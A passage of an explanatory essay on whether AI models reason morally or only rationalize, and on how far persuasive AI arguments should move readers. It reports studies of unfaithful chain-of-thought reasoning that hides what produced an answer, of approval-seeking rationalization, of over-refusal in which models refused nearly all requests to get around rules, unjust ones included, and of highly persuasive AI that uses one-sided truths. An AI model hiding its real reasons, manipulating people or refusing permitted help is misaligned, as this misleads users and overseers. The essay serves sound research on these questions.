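Their proposed tests are designed to make an imitation fail. Some use cases the model is unlikely to have seen in training. UAB Reporter (2026), published by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy, mentions a case of artificial insemination in which a man is both father and half-brother. A system that relies on remembered answers has none for this case, and if it reuses the answer to a familiar question about incest, its reasons may not fit.

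Other tests change one detail at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent system's verdict should reflect that difference, but not whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. The verdict should also stay the same when the answer format changes, yet some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

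These tests would catch a system that had memorised a well-known essay on charity and kept condemning inheritance even after being told that the cheap treatments did not work. They would work less well on a system that predicts raters' reactions, because it too would change its verdict if the raters were likely to notice that the treatments had failed. To tell such a system from a competent one, researchers need changes that matter morally but that raters tend to overlook, or changes that sway raters but don't matter morally.

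Most earlier research did not try to test whether a model's stated reasons produced its verdict. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. The vast majority used prepared scenarios that highlighted what mattered, and the evaluations put more weight on the verdict than on the reasoning.

More recent results are mixed. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes an experiment with 1,000 cases in which his group added irrelevant details or surrounded the case with an unrelated chat transcript. The models still picked out largely the same morally relevant features, whereas in the group's earlier study of 12 cases, models seemed to do worse when the details were distracting. Lazar concedes that the new test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it badly.

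But naming the right considerations doesn't guarantee that they affect the verdict. In another of the group's experiments, users asked for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust or absurd, and in the control cases the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions, which suggests they were responding more to the existence of a rule than to the reasons for obeying it. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. Lazar blames the training and thinks the models are capable of doing better.

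Lazar points out that an agent may also be good at working out the right action but disinclined to take it, or bad at moral reasoning but still disposed to act well.

May does not believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about what models can do, but their argument concerns the quality of models' written reasoning, and they leave open whether models are morally competent.

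### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out some reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the user's message is also part of the input, and it can influence the answer in ways that don't appear in the reasoning. For example, a model might lean towards defending inheritance because the user has said that she has three children, and then write a paragraph about the special duties of parents without mentioning her children.

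Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this kind of omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, and they wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Training later models to reason at length before answering has not removed the problem. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

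An omission of this kind means a reader can't treat the written reasoning as a complete account, though the stated reasons may have contributed to the verdict along with the hidden influence. Experiments like Turpin's can also find only the influences that researchers thought to plant, and many others are possible in a moral question.

Kasat and colleagues looked for mismatches between the reasons language models give and the choices they make in moral dilemmas. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A language model then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86 percent of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20 percent for human adults. Some models, such as Llama 4 Scout,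 gave top-stage reasons for choices that the researchers thought fitted stages three and four better. The researchers call this mismatch "moral decoupling" and suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself.

The evidence that a model's stated reasons did not produce its verdict is weak, though the suspicion is reasonable. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug in the Heinz dilemma, so a choice alone is little evidence of the stage behind it. Reasons and choices were strongly associated across all the models. A model trained on a great deal of moral philosophy would also probably sound unlike the average adult, whether or not its reasons affect its verdicts.

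### Questioning the reasoning and the justification

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, but researchers can still check whether it holds up and whether it matches what the model later tells the user. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) did this for nine models in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They drew 200 highly ambiguous dilemmas from the MoralChoice collection and let the models answer in their own words.

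For each answer, the researchers separated the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification the model gave with it. Seven of the nine models reason before the verdict as a built-in step. The other two, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, did so because they were prompted to.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the main type of argument in each text, using types catalogued by the philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Their catalogue lists common patterns of everyday argument, along with critical questions whose answers could defeat each one. For example, the argument that parents should leave their money to strangers because this would save lives is an argument from consequences. A critic should ask how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports them, and whether the act would have other consequences that count against it. For an argument that appeals to a rule that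 parents must provide for their children, the critic should ask whether the rule covers children who are grown and financially comfortable. Claude adapted the standard questions to the dilemma, and the model under test had to answer them.

Finally, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored every answer on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the claims are reasonable to believe (acceptability), whether they bear on the conclusion (relevance), and whether together they give enough reason to accept the conclusion (sufficiency). The judges also scored the defence as a whole. Scores run from 0 (criterion not met) to 1 (fully met), with 0.5 for partial success. None of the criteria favours a particular verdict, so a utilitarian and a defender of parental duty can both score well.

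| Model | Average score | Defences with at least one failed criterion | Dilemmas where reasoning and justification used different types of argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | unknown (reasoning encrypted) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 23.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 37.5% |
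| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 42.0% |

The models generally defended their arguments well. Their answers were almost always relevant, and they contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only about 2 percent of cases. When they failed, it was mostly because their claims did not support the conclusion well enough.

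All eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score defended that reasoning slightly better than their justification, even though they write the justification for a reader. The advantage was between 0.02 and 0.04 points on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where both texts scored close to the maximum.

This small difference may come from the procedure. A model always had access to its justification, but it had access to its reasoning only when defending that reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude this explanation. Length is a less likely explanation because, although the reasoning was usually longer, Claude's was shorter than its justification and still did better.

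The change in the type of argument is more directly relevant to rationalization. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, every model whose reasoning was available justified its verdict with a different type of argument from the one it had used in its reasoning. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8 percent of the reasoning texts to 16 percent of the justifications, while arguments that weigh an action against a goal and the values behind it became less common. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text. If so, someone who read only the justifications would think consequences mattered more to the verdicts than the reasoning suggests.

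Some of the disagreement probably comes from labelling errors. A text about wills may contain several arguments, and Claude had to pick the most prominent one. If it picked correctly 90 percent of the time, two texts with the same main argument would still get different labels 18 or 19 percent of the time, which is close to the figure for the best models. But random mistakes wouldn't explain why the justifications moved towards consequences, so at least part of the shift seems real. Labelling a sample of texts twice would show how large that part is.

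Another problem is that both judges are language models and were among the models they judged. They agreed in 89.6 percent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. GPT-5.4 judged Claude about as harshly as Claude judged itself, and Claude almost never disagreed with GPT-5.4 about GPT-5.4's few failures, so favouritism doesn't seem to explain the results. But two language models may both prefer a certain kind of argument, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

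The reasoning texts also varied in quality as evidence. GPT-5.4's developer encrypts the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't read it. Only summaries were available for Claude and Gemini, and Henselmans and colleagues cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026) as evidence that such summaries can misrepresent the original reasoning. Llama's output often didn't follow the required format, which made its reasoning hard to tell from its justification and probably distorted its figures.

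Claude's high failure rate shows that the scoring favours claims with fewer qualifications. Low-scoring defences were about as long as high-scoring ones but used more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and Claude was especially likely to qualify its claims when questioned. A model that correctly admits under questioning that charities' figures are uncertain may lose marks for sufficiency, while a system that seeks approval could score better by sounding sure of itself. Henselmans and colleagues say their scores can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

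They take the results as evidence against a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which an imitation of moral reasoning would fail when someone challenged its individual steps. The results do count against a crude imitation that can produce only an opening argument. But philosophers have published objections to most well-known moral arguments and replies to those objections, and a model can learn the replies as it learned the arguments. The system that chose its argument about wills by predicted approval could choose its answers to the critical questions in the same way. Skilled human rationalizers answer objections too. The protocol also compares one text with another, so two texts that both leave out what produced the verdict will still match.

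### Coherence across cases

A system that makes up reasons for each answer separately will have trouble keeping them consistent. If it condemns one family's will because kinship can't make a small gain in comfort outweigh a life, it should apply the same reason to other families, including the user's own. Lazar uses this argument to support testing whether a system's judgments about different cases cohere. He says current models can easily justify any side of a single question, but if their judgments also had to cohere, one could be more confident that their justifications track their motivations.

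Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of statements describing possible outcomes. They concluded that the models have coherent preferences, and that these become more coherent as models get larger. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested one simple form of coherence. They took some of those statements and built a "ladder" for each, with three weaker and three stronger versions of whatever made the outcome good or bad. In an invented example, the original statement is that a village gets a small clinic, the lowest step is a box of bandages, and the highest is a fully staffed hospital.

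Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. One hundred ladders passed. Each model then compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. This gave a win rate for each step against each statement. If p₁ is the win rate of the least attractive step and p₇ that of the most attractive, a coherent model should satisfy

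p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

A model that prefers a clinic to some other outcome should not choose that outcome over a hospital. The score is the percentage of these seven-step sequences in which the model's preference never falls.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
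| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Writing out reasoning first improved coherence in five of these six models, with the largest gains in the GPT family. Size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. A version of GLM-4.5 with only pretraining scored 10.1 percent, so later training seems to make preferences much more coherent. The models did worst on statements about religion and personal freedom, subjects on which people disagree deeply.

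Confusion about the ladders doesn't explain the failures. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the expected one about 97 percent of the time. They ranked the hospital above the clinic, but their choices did not always match that ranking when they compared each with something else.

The measure is strict, because one small dip fails a whole sequence. Most sequences did rise overall, and the closest curve that never changed direction fitted them well. The measure is also lenient, because a flat sequence passes. This matters for the ranking, since Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, had win rates that barely changed from one step to the next. A flat sequence is coherent if the other statement is far better or far worse than every step, but a model that ignored the steps would also produce one.

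*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models choose coherently between moral wrongs. The models read pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty, fairness or the duty not to hurt others physically, and chose which violation was worse. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disobedience, it should also judge disloyalty worse than disobedience. If it instead judges disobedience worse, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the principles can explain them.

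In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Random choices across the 21 pairs of principles would do so only about once in 400 sets. But when each model saw six groups of stories in two orders, swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 comparisons. In one group, Grok treated physical harm as the worst violation in the original order and as the second least serious in the reverse order.

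Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all of a model's choices, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking did not match the ranking from any separate set. Reporting only the averages would have suggested that these models had a settled view, which they did not show in any single set of choices.

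The researchers inferred each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its answer, before it could reason. Models that reason first might do better. Order also affects people's moral choices, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found with philosophers, so order effects don't set a model apart from human judges. But they do show that something other than the stated considerations affected the model's choice.

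Models that act on their own show similar instability. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models three situations in which they had to act or hold back. In one, an AI system monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review. The researchers worded each situation five ways without changing the facts. Rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always. The group's other study had found that most models of these kinds could defend their verdicts well, so a model can evidently defend a verdict well even when rewording the situation would change it.

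### Why a coherent system can still be wrong

Incoherence is good evidence that something besides the stated reasons influenced the verdicts, but coherence is weaker evidence that nothing else did. If the raters had consistent opinions, the system that seeks approval would reproduce that consistency, and its reasons would fit together across hundreds of cases even though predicted approval had determined every verdict.

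A system can also be mistaken even when its view is coherent and the reasons it gives are its real ones. Someone who believes that only members of his own nation matter morally can apply that principle to taxes, medicine and war without contradicting himself. A system that never gave any weight to the interests of strangers would pass every test of whether it ranks outcomes consistently, provided it also preferred more comfort for relatives to less. Wasson and colleagues accept that a consistent ranking is necessary but not sufficient for the competence they test, since a process with no moral content could produce one.

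Improving one's moral views can require a period of incoherence. A person who comes to think that pigs matter as much as dogs may go on judging some cases by her old view until she has worked out what the new one implies. A coherence test given during that period would rank her below someone who had never questioned their views. Lazar allows for this by modelling coherence on reflective equilibrium, so that a contradiction is a reason to think again.

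Examining the model's internal states would be a more direct way to find out what produced a verdict. Researchers can trace some causal links between these states and the model's output, but Henselmans and colleagues judge that these methods can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. Finding that the internal states encode a fact about the strangers' lives doesn't show that the model used that fact.

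Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers could use their measure as a training reward to make models more coherent. This might give a model steadier values, which would make its behaviour in new situations easier to predict. It might also teach the model which combinations of answers score well, and its score would rise either way. Developers would then need to test it on cases unlike those used in training to tell whether its values had changed.

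## How far a convincing argument should move a listener

Most people who ask a chatbot a moral question can't run experiments to find out what produced its answer. If its argument convinces them, they have to decide how far to change their minds. That should depend on how often an argument would convince them even if its conclusion were false.

### What it is worth to find an argument convincing

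Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that well-off parents act wrongly if they leave their money to their grown children. She then reads an argument for this claim, and it seems sound to her. From her experience of arguments by people, she estimates that such an argument would seem sound 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. Bayes' rule gives her new confidence:

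P(true | seems sound) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.14

She should move from 5 to about 14 percent. Now suppose she learns that the argument came from a system that is very good at making arguments seem sound, whatever their merits. She raises her second estimate from 30 to 80 percent:

P(true | seems sound) = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.056

The same argument should now move her only to about 5.6 percent, because the ratio between her two estimates has fallen from 3 to 1.125. If the ratio were 1, the argument would seem sound equally often either way, and she should stay at 5 percent.

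Philosophers call information of this kind an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support that evidence gave a conclusion without showing the conclusion to be false. In John Pollock's standard example, a wall looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. That removes your reason to think the wall is red but doesn't give you a reason to think it isn't. Similarly, learning that a persuasive system wrote the argument about wills gives the reader no reason to drop below 5 percent, unless false claims of this kind get convincing arguments more often than true ones.

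Readers often don't know who wrote what they are reading. If half the arguments this reader sees come from people and half from persuasive systems, and she can't tell them apart, her second estimate should be 55 percent, the average of 30 and 80. Any argument that seems sound then moves her to about 7.9 percent. Careful human authors lose influence too, because their readers can no longer be sure that a human wrote the text.

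### The argument that persuasive AI undercuts belief

Ari Deller's *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that this loss of support could become pervasive. Deller, a doctoral student in philosophy at Cambridge, starts from two predictions about AI and concludes that the spread of highly persuasive AI-generated arguments would undermine our warrant for beliefs we form through argument. With the intermediate steps filled in, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

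1. Within our lifetimes, AI systems will become far more persuasive than people.
2. It is plausible that these systems will not be reliably truthful, because training them to be truthful is technically difficult.
3. A system that is very persuasive but not reliably truthful will make false conclusions seem nearly as well supported as true ones.
4. Arguments from such systems will be common, and listeners will often be unable to tell them from other arguments.
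5. So the fact that an argument seems convincing will give listeners little reason to believe its conclusion.

Deller adds that such systems could make motivated reasoning worse. Someone who wants to keep eating meat, for example, would never run out of plausible-sounding reasons.

Deller's argument also applies to itself. If convincing arguments no longer support their conclusions, a reader who finds Deller's convincing has little reason to accept it. But its premises about AI can be tested in ordinary ways, so the case for them doesn't depend only on how convincing they sound.

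### Whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people

The prediction about persuasiveness has largely come true for written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with progressively stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

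Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved them by 6.9 points. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points.

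Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, which was not a reliable improvement. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI.

The AI systems were about one and a half times as effective as the debaters, so "far more persuasive" overstates the result. Among people who started out opposed to a proposal, fewer than half (48 percent) supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

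AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it says. The systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and writing speed, they made about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A listener who insists on one short argument at a time might therefore remove much of the advantage, although the study limited the systems directly and didn't test whether listeners could get the same effect by asking.

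These conversations were about policy. Moral questions offer fewer facts to cite, so the size of AI's lead may not carry over. In Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, participants considered everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. They rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the same kind of advice persuaded them equally whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human philosopher.

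### Whether persuasive systems are less truthful

Deller's argument depends only on the premise that persuasive systems won't be reliably truthful. Some researchers think persuasiveness and inaccuracy are more closely linked. In an expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain to earlier studies of political persuasion, one researcher says that the techniques that make a system most persuasive also make it less accurate.

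Newer evidence suggests that persuasive arguments can be inaccurate, but need not be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Across the groups in their first two studies, the number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

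Instructions from the developer or user make a large difference. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that GPT-4o could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them. Telling it to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to strengthen them. This is encouraging because it means that restricting how a system persuades can favour true conclusions over false ones.

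Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, takes a more optimistic view of the research as a whole. In the studies he discusses, the models' most common strategies included politeness and evidence, and the most persuasive strategy was providing facts. He argues that it is good if people change their minds because of facts. This is right as long as the facts are true and fairly chosen, but the listeners in Hackenburg's study could rarely tell whether the facts they heard were true.

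Telling a model to state only accurate information would not be enough either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, suggests that persuasion often works by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, without any explicit lie. An argument about wills could cite real figures on cheap treatments and never mention research on what an inheritance does for a family. Ethical disputes are often about how much weight each consideration deserves, so a one-sided selection of true statements may do more damage in them than a false statement.

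### Whether the truth still has an advantage

The hardest step to establish is that if a system is persuasive and unreliable, its false conclusions will seem nearly as well supported as its true ones. Even a very persuasive system might be much more convincing when it argues for something true, because there are better evidence and arguments to draw on.

The closest measurement comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed some of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and always disagreed with the participant's earlier answer in the final conversation.

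Human advisers won people over 65 percent of the time when they argued for the correct answer and 33 percent when they argued for the wrong one. GPT-5's figures were 78 and 63 percent. In the example about wills, a reader who used the human figures as estimates would move from 5 to about 9.4 percent, and one who used GPT-5's would move to about 6.1 percent. The gap between correct and wrong answers was smaller for GPT-5 than for humans, but that difference was not statistically reliable, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI weakens the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. When Jones and colleagues pooled suitable conversations from all four experiments, the AI systems succeeded 81 percent of the time with correct answers and 71 percent with wrong ones, a ratio of 1.14, which is close to the 1.125 in the invented example.

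The advantage of arguing for the truth also depended on how confident the listener had been. For people who had been 90 percent confident in their original answer, the pooled data imply that AI advisers would convince them about 77 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 60 percent when arguing for a falsehood. For people who had been only 50 percent confident, the implied figures were 83 and 82 percent, so being convinced gave them almost no evidence that the AI was right.

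These figures support a weaker conclusion than Deller's. Being convinced by an AI system is still some evidence that its conclusion is right, at least for a listener who already knows something about the subject, but it can be very weak. The questions also had definite answers, and participants changed their answers for many reasons, not only because they found an argument sound. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already favoured, even though their arguments for the opposite positions tended to get higher ratings for quality.

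A listener could do better by learning how reliable a particular system is. In another of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser was either always right or always wrong in the first four conversations. In the fifth, both kinds of adviser argued for a wrong answer against a participant who was confident and correct. Participants who had seen the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously unhelpful adviser 21 percent of the time. Those without that feedback gave in to the previously unhelpful adviser 48 percent of the time and to the previously helpful one 38 percent of the time. People seldom get such feedback on moral questions, so a listener has little evidence for choosing between 30 and 80 percent.

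A good record also led participants to trust the adviser when it was wrong. Those who had received feedback and seen it be right four times accepted its wrong answer 67 percent of the time. The same could happen to someone who finds a chatbot reliable on tax law and then trusts its advice about her moral duties to her children.

### Whether the origin of an argument should matter

One objection is that an argument's quality depends on its premises and logic, so a listener should judge it on those and ignore who or what wrote it. Landes and colleagues defend a version of this view. They distinguish deferring to an adviser, which makes sense only if the adviser is credible, from evaluating the adviser's reasons for oneself. Even if we think someone is lying or doesn't care about the truth, we can rationally change our minds when their reasons strike us as good. They think people should evaluate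 the reasons in AI moral advice for themselves rather than defer to it, since this lets them develop their own moral understanding.

Schwitzgebel replies, in the July 2026 post that Daily Nous excerpted, that authorship is "evidence about evidence". A text is more likely to be worth taking seriously if an expert wrote it, even if an AI system could have produced the same words. He compares an article by the well-known philosopher David Chalmers in a leading journal with one by an unknown author on an obscure blog. Both may be good, but a reader with limited time has better reason to start with Chalmers.

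Another of his reasons is that an expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of, and readers absorb an author's phrasing and presuppositions without examining them. Having an expert approve an AI-written text afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because it is easy to accept a word that is only approximately right.

Dale Miller, a Daily Nous reader, objected that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. Another commenter answered that papers vary widely even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees. Miller granted that he would prefer a paper by someone he respected, but he wasn't sure how much he would prefer an unknown human's paper to an AI system's.

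Another reader questioned Schwitzgebel's assumption that human experts think better than language models. The general point about evidence survives this objection, but it could lead to the opposite conclusion. If AI systems became more reliable than the average human author on some moral questions, AI authorship would count in an argument's favour.

It can also be hard to tell whether an argument came from an AI. Matthew Braham reported that his colleagues' success rates at telling AI-written from human-written short hotel reviews ranged from 53 to 66 percent, though longer philosophical texts may be easier to identify. And people don't always trust an argument less when they know it came from an AI. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of its arguments. But Dolan (2025), in *AI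 conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, describes a study in which chatbots changed people's beliefs about equally whether or not people recognised them as AI.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A reader may use reasons from a source she doesn't trust, as Landes and colleagues rightly argue, but Schwitzgebel is also right that her judgment of those reasons can be wrong and that the risk of error depends partly on the source. The disagreement matters most when she relies on that judgment but can't check it.

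Landes and colleagues' own results suggest that this is common. In their third study, an AI system defended its moral recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded participants no more than no reasons did, though absurd ones seemed to persuade them less. Participants apparently screened out obviously bad advice and otherwise accepted the recommendation, instead of working through the reasons as the content-only view requires.

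### When a reader can ignore the origin

Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would still be worth reading if an AI system had found it. Mathematicians could accept such a proof without trusting the system, because they or a proof checker could verify each step.

A reader can ignore where a moral argument came from only if she can confirm that the conclusion follows and knows from something other than the argument that the premises are true. Her check also must not rely on her sense of what is plausible, because the system may have learned to exploit it. In the puzzle about the king and the ace, for example, nearly everyone feels that the wrong answer follows, but writing out the possible hands exposes the mistake however persuasive the argument was.

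Checking a long argument step by step is less reliable than it sounds. If a reader has a 1 percent chance of missing an error at any given step, and the errors are independent, her chance of missing at least one is about 1 or 2 percent when one or two steps are faulty, as is usual, and about 18 percent when all 20 steps are. But a system that searches for arguments readers accept will tend to find steps where readers miss errors, so the 1 percent figure no longer applies. A long argument from a persuasive source therefore needs a better check than a careful reading.

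How far an argument should move a listener also depends on its form. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows deductively, no further fact can make the conclusion false. Many moral arguments instead depend on weighing considerations, and one that the author left out can reverse the result. A reader who verifies every sentence of such an argument still has to ask what is missing, especially since an author who chooses considerations for their persuasive effect is more likely to have left out the important ones.

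The argument about wills passes some of these tests. A reader can look up what the treatments cost and how many lives they save, and she can see that the conclusion follows from the premises. Once she has checked those parts, it doesn't matter where they came from. The origin of the premise about kinship still matters, because she can't look that up.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

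Someone who can't find the flaw in an argument may still reject it because the conclusion is too hard to believe. Philosophers call this a Moorean response, after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Sceptics argued that he couldn't know the pencil in his hand existed. Moore answered that he was more certain of the pencil than of any premise in their arguments, so it was more reasonable to reject a premise than to accept their conclusion.

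Probability theory shows why this can be rational. If a conclusion follows from several premises, the chance that it is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false:

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + P(premise 2 is false) + …

If the argument about wills has three premises and the reader gives each of them a 90 percent chance of being true, she must give the conclusion at least a 70 percent chance. If she insists on 5 percent, her doubts about the premises have to add up to at least 95 percentage points, so she must give at least one premise a chance of about 68 percent or less. To be consistent, she has to change at least one of her original opinions, but logic alone doesn't determine which. A Moorean keeps her view of the conclusion and lowers her confidence in a premise, even if she can't yet say what is wrong with it.

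Whether this is reasonable depends on why she was so confident. Moore was confident about the pencil because he could see it. A parent's confidence that she may leave her money to her children could rest on a good understanding of families, but it could also rest on custom or on what she wants to do.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander recommends caution for a different reason in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, whose title borrows psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failures. Alexander found Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history convincing. Then he read a rebuttal and found that convincing too, and the same thing happened with the replies. He concluded that in a subject he didn't know well, his feeling of conviction was almost worthless, and that he should stay with the experts' consensus. In the terms of the example, his two estimates were nearly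 equal.

His advice is harder to follow in ethics than in ancient history, because moral philosophers often have no consensus. The default then tends to be common opinion.

Anthropic has applied a similar idea to an AI system's own reasoning. In January 2026 the company published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have. Under the constitution, Claude should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with basic values most people share as a strong sign that its moral reasoning has gone wrong, however compelling the reasoning seems. These values include opposition to murder, torture and lying, and support for fairness and keeping commitments. Claude may still explore new and controversial conclusions in discussion, but it should have a very strong default towards conventional behaviour.

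Under this rule, Claude could probably still defend the conclusion about wills, which is unpopular but hardly conflicts with basic decency. The rule would count heavily against a further argument that Claude should deceive wealthy parents to redirect their money. It is easier to justify for an AI system than for one person, because a widely used model could repeat the same mistake in a very large number of conversations. People also have an incentive to talk a model into harmful acts with clever arguments.

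All three responses share a serious drawback. They would have led many people to dismiss the early opponents of slavery, whose conclusions contradicted what most of their contemporaries firmly believed. If a reader's 5 percent estimates are well calibrated, one in twenty of the claims she dismisses at that level will be true. She can limit the harm by separating belief from action. At 5.6 percent she has no reason to rewrite her will, but she may have good reason to find out whether the treatments work, since lives depend on the answer. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between exploring a conclusion and acting on it.

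The responses also don't protect against a bad but convincing argument for something the listener already believes. If a chatbot tells Ana that she would still eat meat after ten years of reflection, she won't be suspicious, because she already thought eating meat was acceptable. Someone who distrusts persuasive arguments only when they challenge her will end up more confident in whatever she thought before. To be consistent, she should discount arguments for her own side by the same amount.

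### Who supplies the arguments

The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks the overall supply of arguments poses a greater danger than any single argument. He considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown, but he fears that a few powerful actors could come to dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral, political and social issues.

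When McKenna wrote, research suggested that AI was roughly as persuasive as people in many contexts. Hackenburg's results have superseded that estimate, but McKenna's worry never depended on AI being more persuasive than people. If the available arguments disproportionately favor one side, people can correctly weigh every argument they find and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The discount is also harder to apply when there are many arguments. Suppose the reader meets ten arguments against inheritance, each with the weak ratio of 1.125. If she treats them as independent, their combined ratio is about 3.2 and she should move from 5 to about 15 percent, slightly further than the single human argument would have moved her. But if one system wrote all ten, they may share the same mistake, and together they may be little more evidence than one. She can't correct for this unless she knows they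 have a common source. Patrick Lin, another commenter at Daily Nous, has the related worry that people using AI in online discussions can produce arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

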